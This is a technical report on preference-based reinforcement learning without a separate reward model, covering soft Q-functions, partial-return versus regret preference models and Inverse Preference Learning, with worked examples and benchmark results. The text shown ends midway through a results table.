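# Learning from human preferences without a separate reward model: Q-function and policy-based methods

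## Background: comparisons, rewards and soft Q-functions

Learning from human preferences means training an artificial agent from people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. The agent can be a simulated robot, a program that plays video games or a language model. The usual method first trains a reward model, a neural network that learns from the comparisons to score any behaviour, and then trains the agent to behave in ways that score well. Since 2023, researchers have developed several methods that don't need a reward model. These methods use the comparisons to directly train the agent's policy, a Q-function (a table or network of action values), or a language model's logits (the raw scores from which it computes the probability of each next word).

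Whether a method learns a separate reward model matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. People can test a reward model on new cases before using it to train an agent. Without one, the learned objective is implicit in the trained agent, and people who want to examine it have to calculate it from the agent using a few equations from reinforcement learning.

### Agents, rewards and comparisons

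In reinforcement learning, at each step an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r(s,a), and moves to a next state s'. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. Often a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward one step later worth only γ times as much.

A reward is easy to write down for a board game but hard to write down for scrambling an egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the egg example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They point out that a robot's reward has to be a function of its sensors, and that a robot trained on a rough formula often satisfies the formula without doing what the person wanted. They instead asked people to compare pairs of clips of the agent, each 1 to 2 seconds long. Each person marked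 one clip as better, called them equal, or said that they could not compare them, in which case the pair was left out of the data. A short stretch of states and actions like this is called a segment, and the record of the person's choice is a comparison, or preference label. Contractors needed 3 to 5 seconds for an average pair. Half an hour to five hours of human time was enough for a whole task, with feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did.

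### The Bradley-Terry model and two-stage training

Learning from comparisons requires an assumption about how scores turn into choices. The prevalent one, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), is the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Add up the rewards within each segment (the partial return) and call the two sums R₁ and R₂. Then

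P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)).

Equal sums give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points predicts how often the stronger player wins. The formula predicts frequent mistakes when the sums are close and almost none when the gap is large. But people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

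Summing the rewards is an assumption. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) assume instead that people judge segments by regret, which is how far a segment falls short of optimal behaviour.

The formula depends only on the difference R₁ − R₂, which causes trouble later. Adding 5 to the reward of every step leaves the difference between two segments of equal length unchanged, so the predicted choices stay the same. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the overall level of the reward. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by normalizing their learned rewards to an average of zero. Something similar happens with text, because both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so any amount that depends only on the prompt cancels out.

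Two-stage training first adjusts a reward network's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy to maximise the reward that the network predicts. Christiano and colleagues ran both stages at the same time, showing people new clips of the agent as it improved, and found that this kept the agent from exploiting flaws in the learned reward. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard pipeline for language models. The policy starts from a model that has already learned to imitate good answers, a reward model scores complete answers, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) carries out the second stage.

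The first stage trains the reward network to predict choices between pairs, but the second uses it to steer an agent, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that this mismatch may lead to suboptimal policies. The case for dropping the reward model is mostly practical. In *Inverse Preference Learning*, Hejna and Sadigh (2023) count up to four separate networks in a typical two-stage system, where errors in the reward network pass to the networks that estimate value and then to the policy.

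### Values under a penalty for leaving the reference policy

Nearly all the methods that do without a reward model share one ingredient with the second stage of the old pipeline, a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, π_ref. The reference is usually the policy that training starts from. The agent's goal becomes to maximise the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ [ r(sₜ,aₜ) − β log( π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ) ) ],

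where β sets the weight of the penalty and log is the natural logarithm. If the policy takes an action twice as often as the reference would, that action costs β log 2. Averaged over the policy's own actions, the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero only when the two are identical. In language models the penalty keeps answers plausible as text. It also limits the damage from a reward model with flaws, since a policy that cannot go far cannot go far in a bad direction either.

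Three quantities describe how good things are under this goal. The rest of this report uses them in the form given by Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*.

The soft Q-function, Q(s,a), is the reward to expect from taking action a in state s and then acting optimally, net of the later penalties. It leaves out the penalty at s itself. That omission looks odd, but it means that Q measures what an action leads to, and the price of choosing the action more often than the reference does enters separately, through the soft value:

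V(s) = β log Σₐ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β).

V(s) is what the state is worth under the best penalised policy. The advantage is the difference Q(s,a) − V(s).

The formula for V comes from a small optimisation problem. In a given state the agent wants action probabilities that maximise the average of Q minus β times the divergence from the reference. The solution is

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / β ).

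So the best policy starts from the reference probabilities, raises those of actions with high Q and lowers the rest, and V makes the results add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives Q(s,a) = V(s) + β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)). Substituting this into the quantity to maximise gives V(s) − β KL(π‖π*) for any policy π. V(s) does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest when π equals π*, so no policy does better than π*. Zhang (2026) states the result in the same form in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*. This form is useful because β KL(π‖π*) is exactly how much a policy loses by differing from the best.

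The logarithm also yields the identity on which the policy-based methods depend:

Q(s,a) − V(s) = β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ).

The left side of the identity measures how good an action is, and the right side contains only two probabilities, which any language model can supply. However, the identity holds for the optimal policy, and a half-trained model satisfies it only under whatever reward it happens to be optimal for.

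V is a soft maximum. As β approaches zero, V(s) approaches the largest Q-value among the actions the reference policy takes in that state, and as β grows, it approaches the average Q-value under the reference policy. Computing V(s) exactly requires summing over every possible action. This is feasible for a language model, which has a finite vocabulary, but generally not for a robot arm, which moves continuously. For continuous actions, *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) trains an explicit policy alongside the Q-function.

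### The soft Bellman equation and its inversion

So far Q has a definition in words and no way of being computed. The soft Bellman equation supplies one:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')].

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value V of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. This Q-function is called "soft" because it uses V where ordinary Q-learning would use the largest Q-value in the next state.

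Someone who knows the reward uses the equation to find Q. But it is only an equation, and one can just as well solve it for the reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s')].

Rearranging the soft Bellman equation gives r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s')]. Since V comes from Q, the right-hand side depends only on Q and the environment's transitions. Any Q-function therefore implies the reward for which it is the correct soft Q-function. Garg and colleagues used this rearrangement for imitation learning, where an agent learns from demonstrations, and Hejna and Sadigh applied it to comparisons. Replacing r(s,a) in the Bradley-Terry formula with Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s')] removes the need for a reward network. Methods that fit comparisons in a Q-function rely on this step, and so does the reading of a language model's logits as Q-values. Methods that assume people judge by regret can skip it and work from the advantage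 identity alone.

For a fixed policy, each reward function corresponds to exactly one Q-function and vice versa, so no information is lost in converting between them. Hejna and Sadigh prove this by writing the rearranged equation for all states and actions, without a penalty, as r = (I − γP)Q, where P is the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next. When γ is below 1, I − γP is invertible, so r determines Q and Q determines r. The argument still holds with a penalty, which only adds a known amount at each step when the policy is fixed. Work on language models normally sets γ = 1, which this proof does not cover. For text, *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) proves a matching result between rewards and optimal Q-functions under mild assumptions. Intuitively, this works because every answer ends, so one can start at the last word, where Q equals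 the reward, and work backwards.

The one-to-one match between rewards and Q-functions does not extend to policies. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes this point about IQ-Learn, which can recover a policy and a reward consistent with it, but not a unique reward unless the user adds a further normalisation. Raising every Q-value in one state by the same amount raises V by that amount too, so the formula for π* gives the same policy, but the implied reward changes.

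### Text as a sequence of decisions

Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so it is natural to treat an answer as a series of decisions, called the token-level decision process. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The action is the next token, which is added to the end of the text to form the next state. The process stops when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. When people or a reward model judge only complete answers, the reward is zero for every token except the last, where it is the score of the whole answer.

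What sets this process apart from robotics is that its transitions are certain. A robot that pushes a cup may or may not knock it over, but a model that writes "the" after "open" has written "open the". The average over next states disappears from the Bellman equation, and with γ = 1 the inversion becomes

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s').

A single recorded answer contains the exact state that follows each token, so we don't need to model the environment or average over possible next states.

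Transitions are not always certain, and this matters more as language models do more than write. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* that in a conversation of several turns, the state after a finished reply also includes the user's next message. Zhang observes that when a model calls a tool such as a search engine, transitions are certain only if what came before determines the tool's output. A web search whose results change over time breaks this assumption.

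The older view of text generation treats a whole answer as one action, with the prompt as the only state. Brown and colleagues show that with γ = 1 this view and the token-level view have the same objective, because the divergence between two models' distributions over whole answers equals the expected sum of their token-by-token divergences. The token-level view also defines V and Q for unfinished text.

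### A two-token example

All of these quantities can be computed by hand in a small example. The vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and every answer is two tokens long. The reward, given at the end of the answer, is 2 for AA, 0 for AB, and 1 for BA or BB. Both β and γ are 1, and the reference policy chooses A or B with probability one half at each step.

The calculation starts at the last token. After a first A, the Q-values are just the final rewards, 2 for another A and 0 for B. The soft value of the state is

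V(after A) = log(½e² + ½e⁰) = log 4.195 = 1.434.

After a first B both continuations earn 1, so V(after B) = log(½e + ½e) = 1. Now step back to the start. The first token earns nothing itself, so by the Bellman equation its Q-value is the value of the state it leads to, 1.434 for A and 1 for B. Then

V(start) = log(½ × 4.195 + ½ × 2.718) = log 3.456 = 1.240.

The exponential formula gives the policy's probabilities, which are ½ exp(1.434 − 1.240) = 0.607 for A as the first token and ½ exp(2 − 1.434) = 0.881 for a second A after it.

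| State | Q of A | Q of B | V | Best policy: A | Best policy: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.434 | 1 | 1.240 | 0.607 | 0.393 |
| After A | 2 | 0 | 1.434 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| After B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For the first token, A and B are equally good under the reference policy, because both lead to an average reward of 1. The best policy still chooses A more often, though not by a wide margin, because it also chooses the second token and will mostly choose well. A policy that always answered AA would get a reward of 2 and a penalty of log 4 = 1.386. That leaves 0.614, which is worse than the 1 that the reference policy gets with no penalty. The best policy gets an average reward of 1.462 and a penalty of 0.222, and the difference is the 1.240 in the table.

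The weight β determines the outcome of this trade-off. At β = 0.1, the value after A rises to 1.931, close to the maximum of 2, and the policy opens with A more than 99.9% of the time. At β = 10, the value falls to 1.050 and the policy opens with A only 50.1% of the time.

Running the Bellman equation in reverse recovers the rewards. For the first A it gives 1.434 − 1.434 = 0, which is the correct reward. The advantages along a whole answer add up to its reward minus V(start). For AA the sum is 0.194 + 0.566 = 0.760, and for AB it is −1.240. Subtracting one sum from the other cancels V(start) and leaves the true difference in reward, 2. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this difference to train a language model on pairs of answers. The Bradley-Terry model turns a difference of 2 into a probability of 0.881 that a person prefers AA to AB. The policy chooses a second A with the same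 probability because, with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives both tokens equal probability, the same formula applies to choosing between two tokens and choosing between two answers.

The example also shows that the policy does not uniquely determine the rewards. Suppose both Q-values after A were higher by 0.5, at 2.5 and 0.5, with the Q-values at the start unchanged. The policy would be the same in every state, but the inverted rewards would change: the first A would now have a reward of −0.5, and the reward for each continuation after it would be 0.5 higher. The two versions differ only in how they divide the reward between tokens. AA still totals 2 and AB still totals 0, so no comparison of complete answers could distinguish them.

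### One notation for several papers

Papers in this area use different letters for the same quantities, and some define Q differently. Two variations cause most of the confusion.

The first has no reference policy, and the agent instead gets a bonus for entropy, the randomness of its choices. Schulman and colleagues note that this is the same as a penalty with a uniform reference, up to a constant. In the two-token example the constant is log 2 per remaining token, so the value after A would be 2.127 instead of the 1.434 in the table, and the policy would not change.

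The second variation folds the reference policy into the reward. It replaces r(s,a) with r(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s), which shifts the Q-function by the same term. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the folded Q is never higher than the original. V is unchanged, but its formula no longer includes the reference policy and becomes β log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/β). In *ShiQ*, Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) derive both forms and explain why the folded one suits language models. Folded Q-values divided by β work as ordinary logits, whereas if the logits hold the unfolded Q, generating text requires running the reference model alongside the trained one.

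| Work | Symbol for β | Symbol for π_ref | Difference from the definitions above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman and colleagues | τ | π̄ | None |
| Brown and colleagues | τ | π_b | None |
| Hejna and Sadigh | α | μ | None in the penalised version of their method |
| Zhang | β | μ | The reference is the policy that generated the training data |
| Garg and colleagues | Fixed at 1 | None | Entropy bonus |
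| Hejna and colleagues | α | None | Entropy bonus, so the advantage is α log π |
| Rafailov and colleagues | β | π_ref | Reference folded into Q |
| Clavier and colleagues | β | π_ref | Both forms; the folded Q is also divided by β |
| Yuan and colleagues | β | π_ref | Reference folded in, then everything divided by β |

Folding matters when reading rewards out of a trained model. In the example, the folded Q-values after a first A are 1.307 and −0.693 instead of 2 and 0, because log ½ is −0.693. Both are for final tokens, so the inversion returns them unchanged as rewards, and one has to subtract β log π_ref to get the true rewards. Folding shifts both tokens equally here, but with a real language model as the reference it would lower the values of rare words more, so a rare but excellent word could look like a bad one.

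## Deciding what a preference label measures: total reward or regret

A comparison records which of two segments a person preferred, but not why, so any method that learns from comparisons has to assume a reason. The usual assumption is that people compare partial returns. The main alternative is that they compare regret, which depends on how well the agent acted in the situation it was in.

### Two scores for the same segment

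Both models put a difference of scores into the Bradley-Terry formula. In the partial-return model, the score is the sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret instead:

regret(σ) = Σₜ [ V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ,aₜ) ],

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(first) − regret(second))).

Here V\* and Q\* are the values under optimal behaviour. Each term is an advantage with its sign reversed, so it measures how much the agent lost by taking that action instead of the best one. Knox and colleagues use ordinary values with no penalty for leaving a reference policy, while Hejna and colleagues put the soft values into the same formula. Without a penalty, regret is never negative, and a segment containing only optimal actions has zero regret.

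If transitions are certain and there is no discounting, the values of the states in the middle cancel:

regret(σ) = V\*(start) − [ total reward + V\*(end) ].

Regret therefore depends on the partial return and on how promising the situation was at the start and end of the segment.

The partial-return and regret models make different predictions when the only reward is at a goal. Hejna and colleagues point out that two segments that never reach the goal have equal partial returns, even if one heads towards it and the other heads away. The same happens when each move has a reward of −1 until the agent arrives. Two moves towards the goal and two moves away both total −2, so the partial-return model gives each segment a 50% chance of being chosen. But each move away has a reward of −1 and also adds a move to the remaining journey, so the second segment has a regret of 4 and the first has a regret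 of 0. The regret model therefore gives the first segment a 98% chance of being chosen.

Partial return can also be higher for the worse segment. In another example from Knox and colleagues, one car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape has incurred a penalty so far, so the car about to crash has the higher partial return.

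The two models also differ when outcomes depend on luck. Buying a lottery ticket that wins has a high partial return. Regret is computed from Q\*, which averages over all possible outcomes, so under the regret model buying the ticket was a mistake whether or not it won.

### What unlimited labels would reveal

Knox and colleagues prove that if people followed the regret model exactly and compared every possible pair of segments as many times as needed, their labels would be enough to find a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. A segment has zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal, and no segment can rank above it. The actions in the top-ranked segments are therefore the optimal actions for each state.

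Partial-return labels don't always contain this information. Suppose an agent can either take a certain 0 or gamble, with even odds of winning 11 or losing 10. It should gamble, but it should not if the prize is only 9. Someone who ranks the outcomes without error puts the win first, the safe option second and the loss last in both cases, so the labels are identical. Occasional ranking errors help because their frequency shows how far apart the rewards are.

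Comparisons of equal-length segments don't determine the overall level of the reward, and errors don't help. Suppose the agent gets a reward of -1 per move until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every reward changes none of the predicted choices, but the agent now gets +1 per move, so it does best by never reaching the goal. Regret labels would change, because different actions are now optimal.

This proof is about what labels would contain if people followed the model. Whether they do is a question for experiments.

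### How people chose in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a van crosses a 10 × 10 grid. Each move cost $1, or $2 on brick. Coins paid $1 and the destination paid $50, while roadblocks cost $1 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives. The researchers removed people who did badly on a test of the rules or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

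Each model's score is its cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded choice. Guessing at 50% gives a loss of 0.69. The partial return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model had 0.57. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. Their losses are equivalent to giving the recorded choice a probability of about 54% for partial return and 57% for regret. Some of this loss is unavoidable because people could also answer "same", and no model can score below 0.69 on such a pair.

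A second test used only pairs of segments with the same difference in partial return. People still tended to choose the segment whose situation had improved more from start to end (rank correlation of at least 0.3), which partial return alone can't explain.

The regret model also needed fewer labels. The researchers split the comparisons into equal batches, learned a reward from each batch, and computed the best policy for that reward. With batches of about 18 to 90 labels, regret led to near-optimal driving more often than partial return. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. However, the researchers had collected some of the pairs solely to improve partial return's results, and without those pairs it did worse than driving at random.

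The game was a hard test for regret because the researchers made the best route difficult to work out from most positions. But everyone had learned the exact value of each event, which made the test easier in that respect. People who judge a chatbot or a household robot bring their own goals, and nobody has a list of values to check their preferences against.

A practical drawback of learning a reward from regret is that the optimal values change every time the learned reward changes. Knox and colleagues approximated these values with a set of policies computed in advance, for a reward with six features. Methods that fit a policy directly avoid this step because they can get the advantage from the policy's probabilities.

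### Mistaking advantage or value for reward

Most two-stage systems assume that people judge segments by partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) points out that the partial return and regret models both add up a function over the steps of a segment, and that the procedure for fitting this function is the same. If people actually judge by regret, the function that best fits their labels is therefore the optimal advantage, which the system then passes to a reinforcement learning algorithm as if it were a reward.

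Using the exact advantage as a reward does little harm. The best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less, so the highest possible total is 0, which the agent gets by acting optimally. The optimal policies are therefore unchanged, whatever the discount factor. Learning may be faster, because every mistake immediately receives a negative reward. But the second stage is unnecessary, since choosing the action with the highest advantage gives the same behaviour.

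Because a learned advantage has errors, the best action in a state may score above or below 0 instead of exactly 0. This matters most for loops, segments that end in the state where they began. If any loop has a positive total, the agent can repeat it forever instead of finishing the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the task even when it should keep going.

Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 training runs on 90 small grid worlds with simulated raters. They compared reinforcement learning on the learned advantage with choosing the highest-scoring action. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and the total of the best loop correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Adding extra zero-reward steps after the end of each task moved the highest scores closer to 0, but did not fully solve the problem. Choosing the highest-scoring action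 avoids the problem because adding a constant to every score doesn't change which is highest. This is a point in favour of methods that learn a policy directly from comparisons.

Mistaking *value* for reward is much more dangerous. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) considers people who judge a segment by its reward plus the value of the state where it ends. It proves that if these people compare single moves from the same state, and the reward network scores only states, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant.

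The example has three states. An agent waits in a common state, which it has a 1 in 15 chance of leaving at each step. It then passes through a stepping stone with a reward of −1 and reaches a goal with a reward of 20 before returning to the common state. The best policy averages a reward of 1.12 per step. If the value function is used as the reward, with the common state set to 0, staying on the stepping stone gives 16.8 per step, while the best policy for the true reward averages 2.1. The agent therefore stays on the stepping stone, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

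The advantage avoids this flaw because it subtracts the value of the step's starting state. Staying on the stepping stone gains no value and still incurs a penalty of 1, so its advantage is −2.1.

Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in an Atari agent that Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward function rewarded it for being near the top of the ladder, so it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

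### Raters with mistaken beliefs

The regret model assumes that raters can recognise optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption holds less well when raters have less expertise. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) propose a less demanding model, in which raters add up the reward they see and estimate how well the policy they are watching will do from there. A rater who doesn't know the best policy can still see that a robot is getting closer to a door.

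Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that raters can be wrong about how the world works. Suppose someone wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right, and wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right. They will prefer a segment in which the robot goes left. A system that knows the grid and assumes the rater judges regret correctly will conclude that something valuable is on the left.

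Their solution scores a segment by its bootstrapped return, which is its reward plus the rater's estimate of the final state's value, even if that estimate is wrong. The system learns the reward and the value estimate separately, so the mistaken belief ends up in the value estimate. This table shows when each approach recovers the person's goals, given unlimited comparisons and a system with an accurate model of its environment.

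| How people choose | System assumes partial return | System assumes optimal advantage | System assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Optimal advantage | If their beliefs are correct | If their beliefs are correct | If their beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The approach can need a lot of data. In a simulation on a 5 × 5 grid, Marklund and Van Roy needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error in the reward to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing segments that end in the same state speeds up learning, because the value estimates cancel.

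This objection is serious for alignment because methods that fit a policy directly to comparisons don't learn separate functions for what people want and what they believe will achieve it. If raters think going left is a shortcut, the policy learns to go left, even if they are wrong. This is a drawback in tasks where people want an AI system because it knows more than they do.

### Training people to fit the model

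Another option is to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They measured whether each group's choices fitted the intended preference model better than a control group's.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? |
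|---|---|---|---|
| Showed each segment's score on screen | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate the score | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught them in one game, then tested them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No significant change |

For the last row, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The partial-return group was asked about "better immediate outcomes" and the regret group about "better decision-making".

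Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people out, and the regret group reported more trouble concentrating. Regret training also had less room to improve the fit, because in the new game, untrained people's preferences already fitted the regret model better than the preferences of people trained in partial return fitted the partial-return model.

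Training people to follow a preference model doesn't guarantee a better result. People trained in partial return followed that model more closely, but the rewards learned from their choices led to comparatively poor driving. The researchers' explanation is that partial-return labels can leave the right reward undetermined.

Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to make people count lucky outcomes. It instead moved their choices significantly towards regret, which ignores luck. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because each group had only 9 or 10 people, but the effects are a reason to choose the question and the model together.

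### When the choice makes no difference

For most language-model training, the two models make identical predictions because both answers start from the same prompt and run to the end. As in the two-token example, the advantages of each answer add up to its total reward minus V(prompt), and V(prompt) cancels when the two answers are compared.

This relies on defining regret through the optimal advantage. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) argue that regret should also depend on the policy that produced the segment. This dependence adds a term that does not generally cancel. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also favours regret for language models, arguing that people judge an answer against better ones they can imagine.

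The choice also matters when people compare unfinished answers, or single replies in a longer conversation where nobody knows what the user will write next. Knox and colleagues note that developers of chat models have typically trained them as if nothing came after each reply, without explaining why. If raters judge replies by regret, that assumption is unnecessary, because their judgement already includes how the reply affects the rest of the conversation. If they judge only the reply in front of them, training on their choices doesn't reward the model for asking a clarifying question that would help two turns later.

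## Fitting a Q-function to comparisons: Inverse Preference Learning

Hejna and Sadigh presented Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) at NeurIPS 2023. IPL keeps the usual assumption that people judge segments by partial return, but it replaces the reward network in the Bradley-Terry formula with a Q-function. The policy comes from the same Q-function.

### How the algorithm works

IPL is mainly a method for offline training, where the agent learns from recordings and can't try out actions. It uses a set of comparisons and a set of unlabelled recordings of states, actions and next states. The reference policy is whatever policy produced the recordings. Training repeats the first two steps below many times, and the third step produces the policy.

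1. Update Q on a batch of comparisons. For each step of a segment, the algorithm computes the implied reward Q(s,a) − γV(s'), where s' is the next state in the recording. It adds these up within each segment, puts the two sums into the Bradley-Terry formula, and adjusts Q to make the person's choice more probable. V stays fixed during this update.
2. Update V on the comparisons and the unlabelled recordings together, so that it matches the new Q. This step ignores the labels.
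3. Train a policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving each one a weight of exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β).

A robot arm has too many possible actions to compute V exactly in the second step. An offline algorithm called Extreme Q-Learning (XQL) instead chooses V to minimise the average, over recorded actions, of

eᶻ − z − 1, where z = (Q(s,a) − V(s))/β.

Setting the derivative with respect to V to zero shows that the minimum is where eᶻ averages 1. That rearranges to V(s) = β log(average of exp(Q(s,a)/β)). This is the soft value, with the recorded actions treated as a sample from the reference policy. In the two-token example, the Q-values after a first A were 2 and 0, so this formula gives V = 1.434, as before.

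Most of the experiments use a different rule, from Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), because earlier work on the same benchmarks used it. IQL minimises the squared gap between Q and V, weighted by 0.7 when Q is above V and 0.3 when Q is below, so V settles somewhat above the average Q. For Q-values of 2 and 0, it gives 1.4, which is almost the soft value. The two rules disagree more when the Q-values are far apart. For 20 and 0, XQL with β = 1 gives 19.3 and IQL gives 14. The theory behind IPL therefore describes the XQL version, but most of the evidence comes from the IQL version. On the main benchmark, XQL scored higher than IQL on four tasks and lower on the other four, including one where XQL scored 75 and IQL scored 109.

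The third step works because the recorded actions follow the reference policy, and the weights turn that policy into the best penalised policy. In the locomotion experiments, the exponent was three times the advantage, so an action with an advantage of 1 counted about 20 times as much as one with an advantage of 0.

A two-stage system built on IQL trains five networks: a reward model, two Q-networks, a V-network and a policy. IPL removes the reward model but still trains the other four. Contrastive Preference Learning, a later method, removes the value networks as well. If each segment is a single action from the same starting state, and the episode ends after that action, the V(s') term disappears and Q equals the reward. Hejna and Sadigh show that IPL with XQL then reduces to DPO.

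Because IPL assumes partial return, it will also mistake advantage for reward if people actually judge by regret.

### Why the implied reward needs a penalty

Adding 0.1 to every reward doesn't change the predicted choices between segments of equal length. But with γ = 0.99 it raises every Q-value by 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, because the agent expects the extra 0.1 at every future step. V also rises by 10, so the implied reward rises by 10 − 0.99 × 10 = 0.1. The comparisons don't prevent this shift from happening repeatedly. Many reinforcement learning algorithms work by raising Q until it reaches its maximum, and if the implied reward keeps drifting upwards, there may be no maximum.

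Hejna and Sadigh therefore add a penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the average squared implied reward. The average covers both datasets and weights them equally. They set λ to 0.5 for the locomotion tasks and 4 for the robot arm, and found that moderate changes to λ usually made little difference. Removing the penalty lowered the score on all eight benchmark tasks.

| Task | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
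|---|---|---|
| Hopper, replay data | 73.6 | 10.4 |
| Hopper, expert data | 74.5 | 52.8 |
| Walker, replay data | 59.9 | 4.9 |
| Walker, expert data | 108.5 | 58.8 |
| Lift, skilled operators | 97.6 | 85.2 |
| Lift, mixed operators | 87.2 | 52.6 |
| Can, skilled operators | 74.8 | 25.4 |
| Can, mixed operators | 57.6 | 13.8 |

They argue that Q grows out of control without the penalty. That is probably right, but the penalty term, (Q(s,a) − γV(s'))², is also exactly the error that ordinary value learning would minimise if every reward were zero. It gives an action a high value when the next state has a high value, so what the comparisons establish about one state spreads to the actions that lead there. On the unlabelled recordings, it is the only part of the loss that trains Q. Setting λ to zero removes both effects, so the ablation can't separate them.

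The penalty makes the implied reward unique but not necessarily correct, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* points out for the similar penalty in IQ-Learn. This matters when the agent's behaviour affects how long a task lasts. A squared penalty is smallest for a reward of 0 per move and equal for −1 and +1, although only −1 gives the agent a reason to finish. *O-MAPL* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) extends IPL to teams of agents with a penalty that is smallest when the implied reward is 1. People's comparisons do not affect which of these reward levels the agent gets.

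### What the convergence theorem covers

Hejna and Sadigh prove that IPL converges to the optimal policy for the reward that minimises the preference loss plus the penalty. A two-stage system with the same penalty would fit the same reward. The theorem requires that the reinforcement learning algorithm can find the optimal policy for a fixed reward, and that the penalised loss is strictly convex in the reward, so that it has a single minimum.

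The proof first holds the policy fixed. Each reward then corresponds to exactly one Q-function, so minimising the loss over Q-functions also finds the best reward, r\*. Next, the algorithm improves the policy and fits Q again. Because the loss has only one minimum, the implied reward is again r\*. The new Q-function therefore gives the value of r\* under a better policy, so the Q-values never fall between rounds, and they stop rising at the optimal Q-function for r\*.

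The proof applies to tables with a separate entry for every state and action. A squared penalty on every entry turns the problem into logistic regression with a standard penalty on the weights, which is strictly convex. The experiments instead use neural networks and penalize only the states and actions in the recordings. The proof also assumes that each round of fitting runs to completion, while the actual algorithm takes one small step on Q and then one on V. Even where the theorem holds, r\* is only the best fit to the labels under the partial-return model, with all the ambiguities that model allows.

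### Results on the 2023 benchmarks

For the main test, Hejna and Sadigh used comparisons that Changyeon Kim and colleagues had collected from people. Kim's group built Preference Transformer, a two-stage method whose reward model is a large transformer. Four of the tasks involve simulated robots that hop or walk, and four involve a robot arm that lifts a cube or moves a can. Each task had only 100 or 500 comparisons. Every method in the table used IQL to train its policy. Each score is the average over five training runs, followed by the standard deviation after the ± sign.

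| Task | True reward | Plain reward model | Preference Transformer | IPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, replay data | 83.1 | 70.2 ± 35.0 | 84.5 ± 4.1 | 73.6 ± 6.7 |
| Hopper, expert data | 73.6 | 103.0 ± 5.6 | 69.0 ± 33.9 | 74.5 ± 10.1 |
| Walker, replay data | 73.1 | 68.8 ± 5.6 | 71.3 ± 10.3 | 59.9 ± 5.1 |
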